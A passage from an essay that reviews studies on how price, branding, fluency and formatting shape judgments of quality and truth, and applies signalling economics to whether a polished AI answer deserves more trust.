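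A wine test supports the original finding more directly. In *Expectations influence sensory experience in a wine tasting*, Siegrist and Cousin (2009) gave people positive or negative information about a wine either before or after they tasted it. According to Scientific American's *Grape Expectations*, the wine was a 2006 Argentine red that the critic Robert Parker had scored 92 out of 100. Some participants heard the true score, others heard that it had earned 72, and a control group heard nothing. People who heard the low score before tasting rated the wine lower than those who heard the high score. The difference disappeared when people heard the scores after tasting.

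This design avoids the problem of a suggestive name, because everyone drank the same wine and only the number changed. But people may still have made up their minds while drinking, or paid less attention to a wine they expected to be mediocre. Together, the two studies make it likely that early information affects people during the tasting. It could change the sensation, the attention they pay or the judgement they form while drinking, but it is still unclear which.

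### When a price changes performance

Shiv, Carmon and Ariely (2005), in *Placebo Effects of Marketing Actions*, compared people who bought an energy drink at its regular price with people who bought the same drink at a discount. Many people think such drinks sharpen the mind. The people who bought the drink at a discount solved fewer puzzles. Politeness and brand loyalty are poor explanations for this result, because the study measured how well people performed rather than how they rated the drink.

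The researchers suggest that a low price leads people to expect less from the drink, and that this expectation lowers the benefit they get. They compare this to the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they expect a treatment to work. In a commentary in the same journal issue, *The Quality of Price as a Quality Cue*, Rao (2005) writes that the studies suggest price can influence these expectations without people being aware of it. Unawareness is hard to prove, because people may forget a passing thought about the price or think it too trivial to mention.

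Expectations could plausibly affect puzzle solving through effort. Someone who believes the drink is working may spend another minute on a hard puzzle, while someone who suspects it is cheap stuff may give up. This resembles the suggestion that Swiss pupils tried harder with an attractive phone. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks in which extra effort doesn't help. A gap between the two price groups could mean that paying full price helped people or that the discount hurt them, and only a comparison with people who had no drink can show which.

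Amar, Ariely and Ofir (2011), in *Brand Names Act Like Marketing Placebos*, report a similar effect from brand names. People facing a glaring light read printed words as quickly and accurately as they could, and their pay depended on their performance. Those whose sunglasses had a Ray-Ban tag made fewer errors than those wearing identical sunglasses tagged Mango, a less prestigious brand. They also read faster, so their accuracy did not come from slowing down. The researchers also found that ear-muffs blocked noise better for people who believed the ear-muffs came from the better brand.

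Ariely co-wrote both of these studies and the one on vinegar beer. A direct repeat of the puzzle experiment by an independent team would therefore do more to establish the effect than another variation on the idea.

BizEd (2006), a magazine for business schools, quotes the energy-drink paper's suggestion that placebo effects "may make false claims legitimate". For example, a company might claim that its expensive drink improves thinking more than a cheaper drink with the same ingredients. Customers who believe the claim might then think better after the expensive drink, even though its ingredients give it no advantage.

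### Is the drinker mistaken?

Suppose a $5 wine tastes better to someone because they believe it cost $45. *Cost and Experience* (2009), a post on the beer blog Beervana, quotes researchers who asked whether such an effect is "real economic well being" or "a mistake made by individuals".

The best argument that the drinker is not mistaken is that people drink wine for pleasure, and how good it tastes to someone depends only on their experience of it. If the price makes that experience better, the drinker has got more of what they wanted. We don't think people are mistaken when they enjoy a picnic more because of the view, even though the view doesn't change the food. The studies in which information mattered only when it came early suggest that "I enjoyed this more" can be a true report.

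The best counterargument is that the pleasure depends on a false belief. A drinker who finds the wine delicious usually credits the wine itself, and would be annoyed to learn otherwise. This belief leads people to pay more, to recommend the wine, and to pour it from a decanter for guests who never see the label. If those guests are like the untrained drinkers in the blind tastings, they will not enjoy it any more than a cheap wine.

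Even if the extra pleasure is real, it may not be worth the higher price. In Goldstein's experiment with the bagged bottles, people said they would pay $4.78 more for the $50 wine when they could see what it was. If that sum measures the pleasure that the label and price added, it is far less than the $45 price difference between the two wines. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only 18 economists and graduate students, who did not have to pay the amounts they stated.

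I think the drinker really is enjoying the wine but is wrong about the wine itself. The enjoyment is enough to justify finishing the glass. Whether to buy another bottle depends on whether the drinker would still enjoy it after learning the truth, and on what else the money could buy.

True beliefs can also get in the way of enjoyment. Learning about the vinegar before tasting the beer kept many pub customers from liking a drink that most uninformed customers preferred. If the aim is pleasure, they would have done better to learn about the vinegar after tasting the beer.

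The case is easier when a product has an effect that can be checked objectively. An antibiotic has to clear an infection, and its packaging doesn't affect the bacteria. A patient may really feel better because the pills look expensive but still have the infection, and may delay seeking a treatment that works. A trial in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which pill can test whether the drug works without relying on anyone's impressions.

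Painkillers are closer to wine, because they are partly meant to change an experience. A famous brand name might make the same drug relieve more pain. Carmon told BizEd that he and his colleagues planned to study whether an unbranded but otherwise identical medicine might heal less effectively. If it did, patients would have a good reason to prefer the brand, even though the ingredients were the same.

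A product can also serve several purposes, and a cue may affect only some of them. A Ray-Ban tag on sunglasses may help the wearer read in glare, because reading depends partly on the reader. But the tag cannot make the lenses block more ultraviolet light, and the wearer cannot feel how much they block.

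## Does a fluent presentation make an explanation seem truer or better taught?

In several experiments, a fluent lecture made people feel they had learned more and raised their opinion of the lecturer, often with little change in what they learned. The evidence that easy-to-read text seems truer is weaker and comes mostly from studies of one-sentence claims. Other researchers repeated the experiments behind two popular ideas, that a simple chart makes a text more convincing and that a hard-to-read font makes people reason better, and found neither effect.

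These studies are more relevant to AI assistants than the studies of cash machines and beer, because the participants judged statements, instructions and explanations, which make up most of what an assistant produces.

### Readable colours and true statements

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to take in. A sentence can feel easy because it fits what the reader already knows or because the print is clear. The theory is that people notice the ease but often mistake its cause, so clear print can make a sentence feel true.

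In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" seem truer when they are easier to read. On a screen, 229 students read 32 statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the hard-to-see statements true about as often as chance, and the clearer ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

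Using ease as a clue is not necessarily foolish. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn from experience that ease and truth tend to go together. If so, a reader who knows nothing else about a statement can reason that

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / P(easy).

Suppose half of all statements are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel easy to read. Then a statement that feels easy to read has a 60% chance of being true. But if the ease comes only from the colour of the letters, true and false statements feel easy equally often, and the chance is 50%. A reader who still takes ease as a sign of truth is applying a rule that usually works to a case where it doesn't.

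The experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect* support this account. After a training phase in which easy statements were usually false, people judged easy statements less likely to be true. Those trained with statements that colour contrast made easy or hard to read also applied the lesson to statements that were easy because they had seen them before. So whether people treat ease as a sign of truth depends partly on their past experience.

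The colour effect has become doubtful. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies and found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, discuss a refinement of the theory in which ease matters mainly in comparison with what came before. Aktepe and Heck tested this too, and found that a sudden switch from faint to clear text did not affect truth judgments either. After pooling their results with the published ones, they concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

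Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and its effect on perceived truth is better supported. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repeated statements seemed truer by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for the tendency of small studies to show large effects. An answer that states its main claim in a heading, in the text and again in a closing summary might benefit from this. But easier reading may not be the only cause, since someone who has met a claim before may think it came from several sources.

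### Instructions that look like hard work

Ease of reading can also affect how difficult a task seems. In *If It's Hard to Read, It's Hard to Do*, Song and Schwarz (2008) gave people the same instructions for an exercise routine in either Arial, a plain font, or Brush, which imitates slanted handwriting. Arial readers expected the exercise to take 8.2 minutes, and Brush readers expected 15.1. In their review of the research, Song and Schwarz add that Arial readers thought the exercise would flow naturally, while Brush readers feared it would drag.

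The harder font makes the instructions slower to read, but it doesn't make the exercise longer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Read all about it* (2008), the study had only 20 students. With ten in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, about 1.3 standard deviations or more, and a study that small often exaggerates the effects it does find. University of Michigan News' *If it's hard to read, is it hard to do?* reports that the harder typeface raised ratings of difficulty in all of the researchers' several studies. That makes the finding more believable, although the same two people ran every study.

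### The Dr. Fox lecture

Teaching provides better evidence, because researchers can test what people learned as well as ask them about it. In the most famous study, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) asked learners but did not test them. They wanted to know whether an impressive lecturer could leave experienced learners satisfied that they had learned something from meaningless content (Knight, *The Dr. Fox Effect*, 1977).

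Researchers hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and gave him an invented biography and the name Dr. Fox. Armstrong (1980) describes his talk, "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", as an hour of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, with half an hour for discussion. Across three sessions, 55 people heard it, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found it clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

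The study shows that an audience can fail to spot nonsense, but it gives little evidence of how much the delivery contributed. There was no dull version of the same talk, or sensible version with the same charm, to compare the ratings with. The audience may have been polite to a visiting expert, or blamed their own ignorance of game theory for what they didn't understand. They also took no test, so the study can't show how closely their sense of having learned matched what they actually learned.

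A later experiment fixed most of these problems. Its abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, describes 207 students who watched lectures that varied in content and in "seduction", or how engaging the delivery was. The students rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. They rated seductive lectures higher. They also rated lectures with more content higher, but only when the delivery was dull.

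Thin content lowered the ratings of a dull lecturer but not those of a charming one. The experiments on portals and coffee machines tested for this kind of masking and did not find it. The abstract doesn't report the size of the difference, and some of it could be a ceiling effect, in which ratings already near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

In the same experiment, students who watched the seductive lectures did better on the test, as did students who watched the lectures with more content. In an earlier experiment by Coats and Smidchens, listeners learned more from a fixed script when the speaker delivered it with gestures and a lively voice. A charming lecturer may therefore deserve some of the higher rating, even though the rating no longer shows whether the lecture had enough content.

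### Fluent lecturers and the feeling of learning

In 2013 Shana Carpenter, a psychologist at Iowa State University, and three colleagues showed students a short video of a science lecture, delivered either fluently or haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version believed they had learned more, and rated the instructor significantly higher for preparedness and effectiveness. But Times Higher Education reports that the fluent group scored only slightly higher on the test, and the difference was not significant.

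BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) points out that the lecture was very short. Over an hour, students might stop listening to a fumbling lecturer, and over a term they might stop coming. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues then had the same instructor give a longer, 22-minute lecture either fluently or hesitantly, and students again rated the fluent version higher. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues then found, as their title says, that *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

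The effect on confidence is better established than the lack of an effect on learning. It has appeared repeatedly, although Carpenter took part in all three studies. A small gain in learning is easy to miss, and the experiment with 207 students did find one. The lectures in that experiment may have differed in more than smoothness, however, since an engaging lecturer can also hold attention with jokes and enthusiasm.

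Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* distinguishes fluent delivery by a lecturer from the fluency that comes from fonts. Its author doubts that contrived differences in print affect how people study, and recommends research on realistic differences such as delivery. An AI assistant's confident, well-organised wording is probably more like a lecturer's fluent delivery than like easy-to-read print.

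### Students who felt they learned less

Students in introductory physics at Harvard scored higher on a test after an active class than after a lecture, but felt that they had learned more from the lecture (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019, *Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning*). An experienced, highly rated instructor gave the lecture. In the active class, students worked on the material in groups and then got feedback from the instructor. Both classes used the same content and handouts. The researchers assigned students at random, and each student attended one class of each kind, as Meristem's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* explains.

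Students explained some of this in interviews. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, they found the active class "disjointed", disliked the frequent switches between group work and feedback, and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, an article about the study for general readers, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that the struggle is a sign of learning. They compare the lecture to a medical treatment that makes patients feel cured without curing them.

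The study shows that students choosing between the two classes by how much they felt they had learned would have picked the one in which they learned less. It doesn't show that polish reduces learning, because the two classes differed in what the students did and neither had a clumsy lecturer for comparison. Students might well have learned even less from a clumsy lecture than from the polished one.

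Other studies give mixed evidence on how general this is. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in courses with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that these students, who already had degrees, may be better at judging their own learning. The questions also covered enjoyment and the instructor's effectiveness, so the answers may reflect how much students liked the sessions as much as how much they thought they had learned.

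### Simple charts and scientific decoration

In 2014 Tal and Wansink reported that adding a bar chart to a short text about a new drug made people more likely to believe that the drug worked. The chart only repeated two numbers from the text, so they concluded that it persuaded people by looking scientific. In their first experiment, 10 of the 31 people who saw no chart said that the drug didn't really reduce illness, compared with 1 of the 29 who saw one.

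In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen suspected that the chart had helped people understand the numbers. They repeated the experiments four times, with 623 people in total. In the first, the text said that 87% of people caught a cold without the drug and 47% with it. Participants gave their opinion of the drug, then estimated how many of 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold would still catch one if they took it. The best answer is 11, since 47/87 of 20 is 10.8.

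Dragicevic and Jansen measured each person's error on a scale of log-odds, which treats a given difference as more serious when it is close to 0% or 100%:

error = |ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))|,

where *p* is the proportion the person gave and *q* the correct one. An answer of 11 has an error of about 0.04, and an answer of 5 has an error of about 1.26. In the table below, a ratio under 1 means that people who saw the chart made smaller errors.

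| Experiment | People | Effect of chart on belief in the drug | Error with chart ÷ error without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | No evidence of a rise | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| 2 | 164 | No evidence of a rise | 0.91 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| 3 | 176 | No evidence of a rise | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| 4 | 160 | Fell | 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.42 |

In the first experiment, 90% of people without the chart and 87% of people with it said the drug worked. The fourth experiment recruited only Americans, to match the original study more closely, and the chart made them more sceptical. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain this, but they wondered whether the bar labelled "Control" had reminded people that the numbers came from a trial and could be wrong.

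Taking the four experiments together, they judged that the chart probably improved understanding slightly and did not increase belief. The gain in understanding is uncertain because the clearest result came from the first experiment, where the text spelled out every number in words and only the chart used digits. FORRT's online record of replications, in its entry *Blinded with science*, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study.

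Their main lesson is that an experiment on whether charts persuade people also has to measure comprehension. They suggest comparing the effects on belief and comprehension in standard deviations. If belief rises much more than comprehension, the chart has probably persuaded people partly by its appearance. Someone testing whether headings make an AI's answer more convincing could make the same comparison.

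Evidence on other kinds of scientific decoration is mixed. Dragicevic and Jansen cite studies in which nonsense mathematics raised people's opinion of research abstracts and irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying. These additions presumably make a text harder to read, so if they impress people, they do so by suggesting expertise rather than through ease of reading. But the related claim that pictures of brains make science articles more convincing has replicated poorly. Robert Michael and colleagues found no sign of the effect in the first attempt to repeat it, with 197 people, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*.

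Photographs seem to have a more reliable effect than charts. *The photo-truthiness effect* reports six preregistered experiments in which people more often judged a claim true when it came with a photo that gave no evidence for it, although for some claims the photo had the opposite effect. A photo may make a claim easier to imagine, while a chart draws attention to the numbers.

### Do hard-to-read fonts make people think harder?

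If easy-to-read text makes people less critical, hard-to-read text might make them more careful. Developers could then help people catch an AI assistant's errors by making its answers harder to read. The best-known evidence came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the original experiment, people solved more of the problems when the font was hard to read.

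*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font made no difference to how many problems people solved. It slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason.

The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016) reports 40 participants in the original experiment and more than 7,000 in the pooled data. If half saw each font, the original experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, while the pooled data could detect one of about 0.07. The original result could therefore be due to chance, and the pooled data would probably have shown any effect large enough to matter.

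Meyer and colleagues also found no effect among people of higher or lower ability, or in different settings. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found none either, regardless of people's skill with numbers. The most secure finding about fonts is that hard-to-read ones don't help people solve problems, although Collins complains in *The study that just won't die* that people keep citing the original study.

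A summary from Princeton describes a school experiment in which pupils who read their course materials in hard-to-read fonts did better on ordinary classroom tests than randomly chosen classmates. The researchers warned that weaker or easily discouraged pupils might give up. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues later tested Sans Forgetica, a font meant to improve memory by being slightly hard to read, and found no benefit (*Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*).

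### When easy reading is a benefit

Ease of reading helps when it saves effort that would have taught the reader nothing about the content, such as deciphering faint letters or an ornate font. Working out a physics problem, by contrast, does teach physics. In Aktepe and Heck's studies, people read the clear statements faster and were no more gullible about them, so the clear print was an improvement.

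Arranging the same facts differently can also save readers effort. Dragicevic and Jansen summarise research in which tables worked best for finding exact values, while charts were generally better for estimates and comparisons. In one of the studies they describe, people compared two quantities about as accurately from a small table as from a bar chart, but faster from the chart. Someone comparing loans from two banks might therefore prefer a table for checking the exact fees and a bar chart for seeing which loan is cheaper.

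A readable page can also get people to start something worthwhile. Song and Schwarz point out that people are more likely to do something if it requires less effort, so a plain font might persuade someone to try an exercise that would have looked too demanding in the Brush font. That person could be annoyed to find that the routine takes 15 minutes, and an honest estimate of the time would help more than either font.

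Ease becomes a problem when people use it to judge something else, such as whether a claim is true or whether they have learned it. After a fluent lecture, a student may stop revising too early because the material seemed clear. The BPS Research Digest's article on Carpenter's lectures passes on the advice to ask "can I explain it clearly?" instead of whether it seemed clear when somebody else explained it.

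## When is good presentation a reliable sign of quality?

Good presentation is a reliable sign of quality when it costs bad producers more than good ones, or earns them less. This usually requires that buyers find out a product is bad after buying it and can penalize the producer. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s for university degrees and advertising, and it explains why trusting a famous brand can be sensible. The argument applies poorly to the formatting of AI answers, because a language model can add headings to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

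### Why buyers can believe a costly sign

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see their education, but applicants can get more of it by spending money, time and effort. Spence argued that education can distinguish more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive ones can get it with less money, time or effort.

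In his example, half-hearted workers produce 1 unit and able workers produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2, and it does nothing for anyone's productivity. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education is able, and pays them 2 instead of 1. The less productive workers will skip education if

1 > 2 − *y\**,

and the able ones will get it if

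2 − *y\**/2 > 1.

Both hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 1.5, an able worker who qualifies ends up with 1.25 after costs, which is more than the 1 they would get without qualifying. A less productive worker who qualified would end up with only 0.5. So only the able workers qualify, and the employer's belief turns out to be right.

If the threshold is too low, education stops being a reliable sign of productivity. At 0.8, even the less productive workers gain by qualifying, since they keep 1.2 after the cost of education, so everyone qualifies. The employer then finds that many hires are less productive than expected and stops paying extra for education. Spence called an employer's belief self-confirming when the results of hiring do not contradict it. If education cost both groups the same, no threshold would separate them, because qualifying would be worthwhile for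 both groups or for neither.

An informative sign can still be wasteful. Suppose 30% of workers belong to the less productive group. If no one got an education, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.7. With the education threshold at 1.5, the able workers are left with 1.25 after the cost of their education, and the others get 1. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, but every worker is poorer.

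Spence also noted that a sign may be informative for some jobs and useless for others, because the ability needed for one job may make the sign easier to produce, while the ability needed for another may not. For example, a Victorian employer might have learned a good deal about a clerk from neat handwriting, but nothing about a surgeon.

### Advertising and the customer who comes back

A degree is easier for good workers to earn than for bad ones, but a television advertisement costs the same whoever buys it. Advertising can therefore signal quality only if it is more profitable for good producers. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) explains why it might be.

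Nelson argued that customers can learn little directly from what most advertisements say. A claim that Pepto-Bismol treats upset stomachs is believable, because it attracts customers with stomach aches and puts off those with athlete's foot, so the firm may as well make a stomach remedy. A claim that it is the most soothing remedy is worthless, because the makers would say so even if it were the least soothing. He concluded that the useful information is the fact that the brand advertises.

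An advertised brand has to recover the cost of its advertising, so it could easily be a worse buy. Nelson expected advertised brands to be better buys mainly because firms that give more value for each dollar of production cost gain more by expanding, and they expand both by advertising and by offering a better deal. Brands that people buy again also gain more from being remembered. His evidence for part of this was thin. In three issues of *Life* from March 1972, he found six brands claiming to be the largest in their class and none advertising a lower rank. This suggests that advertisers expected popularity to impress shoppers, but it doesn't show that the popular brands were better.

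Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, turned the idea into a formal model that depends on repeat purchases. As Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) summarise it in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, makers of better products get more repeat sales, so they earn more in the long run from advertising that wins a first sale.

A simplified version shows how this works. A campaign costing *A* persuades *N* people to try a soup, each can earns a profit of *m*, and satisfied customers buy *R* cans in all, while disappointed ones buy only the first. The campaign pays for a good soup and not for a bad one when

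*Nm* < *A* < *NmR*.

If a $2 million advertising campaign attracts a million new customers and each can earns a profit of 50 cents, a bad soup that each customer buys once earns $500,000. A good soup that each customer buys ten times earns $5 million. The campaign is profitable only for the good soup, so a shopper who sees it can reasonably expect the soup to be good, even if the advertisement shows only a celebrity holding a spoon.

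This depends on the firm surviving until customers return. Lai and Ng (2023) extended the model to firms that may fail before then. If the soup company has only a 20% chance of surviving past the first sale, the good soup's expected takings fall to $1.4 million, and the same campaign no longer pays.

The link between advertising and quality also depends on the model's assumptions. Bagwell and Overgaard (2005), in *Look How Little I'm Advertising!*, removed repeat purchases and let advertising raise demand directly. Heavy advertising is not a sign of quality in their model, because the better firm sets itself apart by advertising less, and charging more, than it would if buyers already knew how good its product was.

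Price is similarly ambiguous. In their review of this research, *No Pain, No Gain*, Kirmani and Rao (2000) explain that a very low introductory price can be a good sign, because the seller loses money at first and can recover it only if customers return. For this to work, the price must be lower than a bad producer could afford to match, and enough customers must be willing to pay more later. A high price can also be a good sign, if a bad producer charging it would lose buyers who care about quality after one purchase and would never attract bargain hunters.

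The evidence that real markets work this way is mixed. Kirmani and Rao found that correlational studies generally supported the predictions for advertising and brand names, but gave little support to the prediction for low introductory prices. According to Lai and Ng, it is still unsettled whether advertising signals quality. In experiments, shoppers did not spontaneously reason as the theory requires, and some took very heavy advertising before a launch as a sign of desperation.

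### What has to be true

Most of the conditions in the table come from Kirmani and Rao, as do several of the examples.

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot already see the quality | Baby food, for new parents | The style of a dress |
| The sign costs bad producers more, or pays them less | A warranty on an appliance, since bad ones need more repairs | A claim to be "most soothing" |
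| Buyers find out the quality later | A can of tuna | A light bulb with a 1,000-hour warranty, because few people count the hours |
| Buyers can punish a bad producer | A soup people buy every week | A roadside restaurant whose customers never return |

Kirmani and Rao add that buyers should understand the producer's incentives, and say this requirement may be the theory's greatest weakness. People who cannot judge a vacuum cleaner would have to know the manufacturer's profit margins. But buyers may not need to understand this much. The employer in Spence's model only needs to notice that people with more education have done better work. Similarly, a shopper who has found well-known brands less disappointing than unknown ones can rely on them without ever thinking about repeat sales.

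### Qualities people can and cannot check

Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before buying, from experience qualities, which show up only in use. His examples were the style of a dress and the taste of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Car repairs are a typical case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a customer who worries that a repair was unnecessary still worries after the car runs and the bill is paid.

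Presentation matters least for search qualities, which buyers can check before they buy. It can be a good guide to experience qualities, which buyers discover through use, because a seller who disappoints them can lose their business. It is least trustworthy for credence goods, whose quality buyers often can't judge even after use, and for these goods buyers also have the least other information to rely on.

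The boundaries between these types of goods aren't firm. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give wine as an example of an experience good, but a stated price changed people's ratings in tastings, so drinking a wine doesn't always reveal its quality independently of the packaging. A single product can also have qualities of every type. A restaurant meal, for example, has a price on the menu, a taste, and a kitchen that the diner never sees.

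AI answers also vary in how easily users can check them. Someone who asks an assistant for a program to rename 500 photographs can run it on a few copies and see at once whether it works. That test is a much better sign of quality than neat comments in the code. But the program may also overwrite files with duplicate names, which the user could discover months later, and a program that handles passwords may have a security hole that its user never discovers.

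A cook can test an AI assistant's recipe in an evening. If the cake collapses, the cook knows something went wrong, though perhaps not whether the recipe or the oven was to blame, and may stop asking that assistant for recipes. An unsafe cooking time for chicken is harder to catch, because food poisoning may not appear until the next day and the cook could easily blame another meal.

A summary of a tenancy agreement is closer to the car repair. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting, the tenant may give up the deposit and never learn of the mistake. A lawyer could make the same mistake, but bad advice can damage a lawyer's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Like a warranty, these risks penalize the lawyer only if the advice is bad. Headings in an assistant's summary carry no such penalty if the summary is wrong.

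The company behind the assistant does have a reason to make it accurate, because subscribers who catch errors in recipes and programs may cancel. Nelson's argument could apply to the company's brand and advertising. But the pressure to keep subscribers is weakest for answers nobody checks, and it rewards a good record across thousands of answers. It gives no reason to think that the assistant's best-formatted answers are more accurate than its others.

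### How far polish should change a belief

The value of polish depends on how much more common it is among good products than among bad ones. Suppose 60% of the products in a market are good, and 80% of the good ones are polished. If 30% of the bad ones are polished too, the chance that a polished product is good is

P(good | polished) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%.

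If 75% of the bad ones are polished, it is

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.48 / 0.78 ≈ 62%.

In the first market, polish raises the buyer's confidence that a product is good from 60% to 80%, and a lack of polish is a serious warning, since only 30% of unpolished products are good. In the second, polish raises the buyer's confidence by less than two percentage points, and 55% of unpolished products are good. Good products look equally polished in both markets, but more bad producers in the second have learned to make their products look polished too.

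If 80% of polished products are good in one market and 62% in another, a buyer who moves from the first to the second without realising it will overestimate the chance that a polished product is good. Readers of AI answers may be making the same mistake. Organising a report takes a person time, and dividing it into sensible sections is probably easier for someone who understands the subject. Tidy human writing may therefore be a reasonable sign of understanding, just as polish is a sign of quality in the first market, and people have had a lifetime to learn this.

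A language model resembles the second market. It writes headings and claims by the same process, and a heading takes about as many words whether or not the claims below it are true. The model can also bold a claim that is false. Training can reward format separately from content, as Zhang and colleagues found with lists.

An AI assistant's formatting could track correctness indirectly. A model might write orderly answers on subjects that were common in its training data and rambling ones on obscure subjects, and it would probably be right more often about the common ones. Researchers would have to measure any such link for each model and each kind of question, by asking questions with known answers and counting how often the right and wrong answers had headings and lists.

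Polish can help people judge answers from a mix of models even if it is unrelated to correctness within each model. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and formats 90% of its answers, while a weak one is right 50% of the time and formats 40%. Each formats its right and wrong answers equally often. Someone who receives equal numbers of answers from both, without knowing which model wrote each one, will find that 71% of the formatted answers are right, compared with 65% of all the answers. The formatting helps because a formatted answer is more likely to have come from the strong model. Zilinskas and colleagues raised a similar possibility about their voting data.

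Developers can easily remove this hint by training the weak model to format 90% of its answers too. Formatted answers are then right only 65% of the time, the same as the rest. The hint also doesn't help people who already know which model they are using, as nearly everyone outside a comparison site does. They would do better to consider how often the model has been right about similar questions. If a model is right 90% of the time, the percentages from the second market would raise a reader's confidence in a polished answer only to about 91%.

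### What informed shoppers buy

One way to test whether a brand is a reliable sign of quality is to look at what people buy when they can judge quality without it. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) did this for headache remedies in the United States. At the time, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 at the pharmacy chain CVS, while 100 CVS own-brand tablets with the same dose of the same active ingredient cost $1.99.

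"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" used records of more than 77 million shopping trips between 2004 and 2011, from households that scanned the barcodes of what they bought. Surveys of the same households asked for their occupations and for the active ingredient in each of five well-known painkillers. Shoppers on average identified 59% of the ingredients correctly, and pharmacists 89%.

Pharmacists chose national brands for 9% of their headache remedies, while the average household did so for 26%. Pharmacists and doctors may differ from other people in income or in where they shop, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared households in the same chain, region and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. A household whose main shopper was a pharmacist or doctor was still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store's own brand. Shoppers who could name every ingredient were 19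 points more likely to buy it than those who could name none.

General education does not explain this well. Registered nurses knew far more about headache remedies than lawyers, who had more schooling and higher pay. The knowledge was also fairly specific, since working in health care did not predict which brand of salt or sugar people bought.

To infer a mistake from these choices, Bronnenberg and colleagues compared what shoppers think the brand is worth with what it is really worth to them. A shopper buys the national brand if its perceived extra value, Δ*v*, is at least as large as the extra price, Δ*p*. If the true extra value is Δ*ṽ*, the purchase is a mistake when

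Δ*v* ≥ Δ*p* > Δ*ṽ*,

and the loss is Δ*p* − Δ*ṽ*. Someone who thinks Bayer's name is worth $5, when it is really worth $1, pays $4.30 extra and loses $3.30. The pharmacists' choices stand in for Δ*ṽ*. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated that if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors do, and prices stayed the same, shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4% of what they spend on them.

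The gap was much smaller for most other products. Chefs chose the store brand for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda purchases, compared with 60% for other people. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average, and chefs were more likely than other people to buy one in 93 of them. So for most food, experts still think a well-known brand is worth paying for.

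That doesn't prove that the brand is better. The test can expose mistakes that experts avoid but not mistakes they share, and experienced wine tasters were at least as easy to mislead as other people. Experts may also be unable to check the quality that matters. A pharmacist knows that two tablets contain the same drug, but cannot see whether a particular batch is contaminated. In 2006, a manufacturer recalled store-brand acetaminophen because some pills could contain metal fragments.

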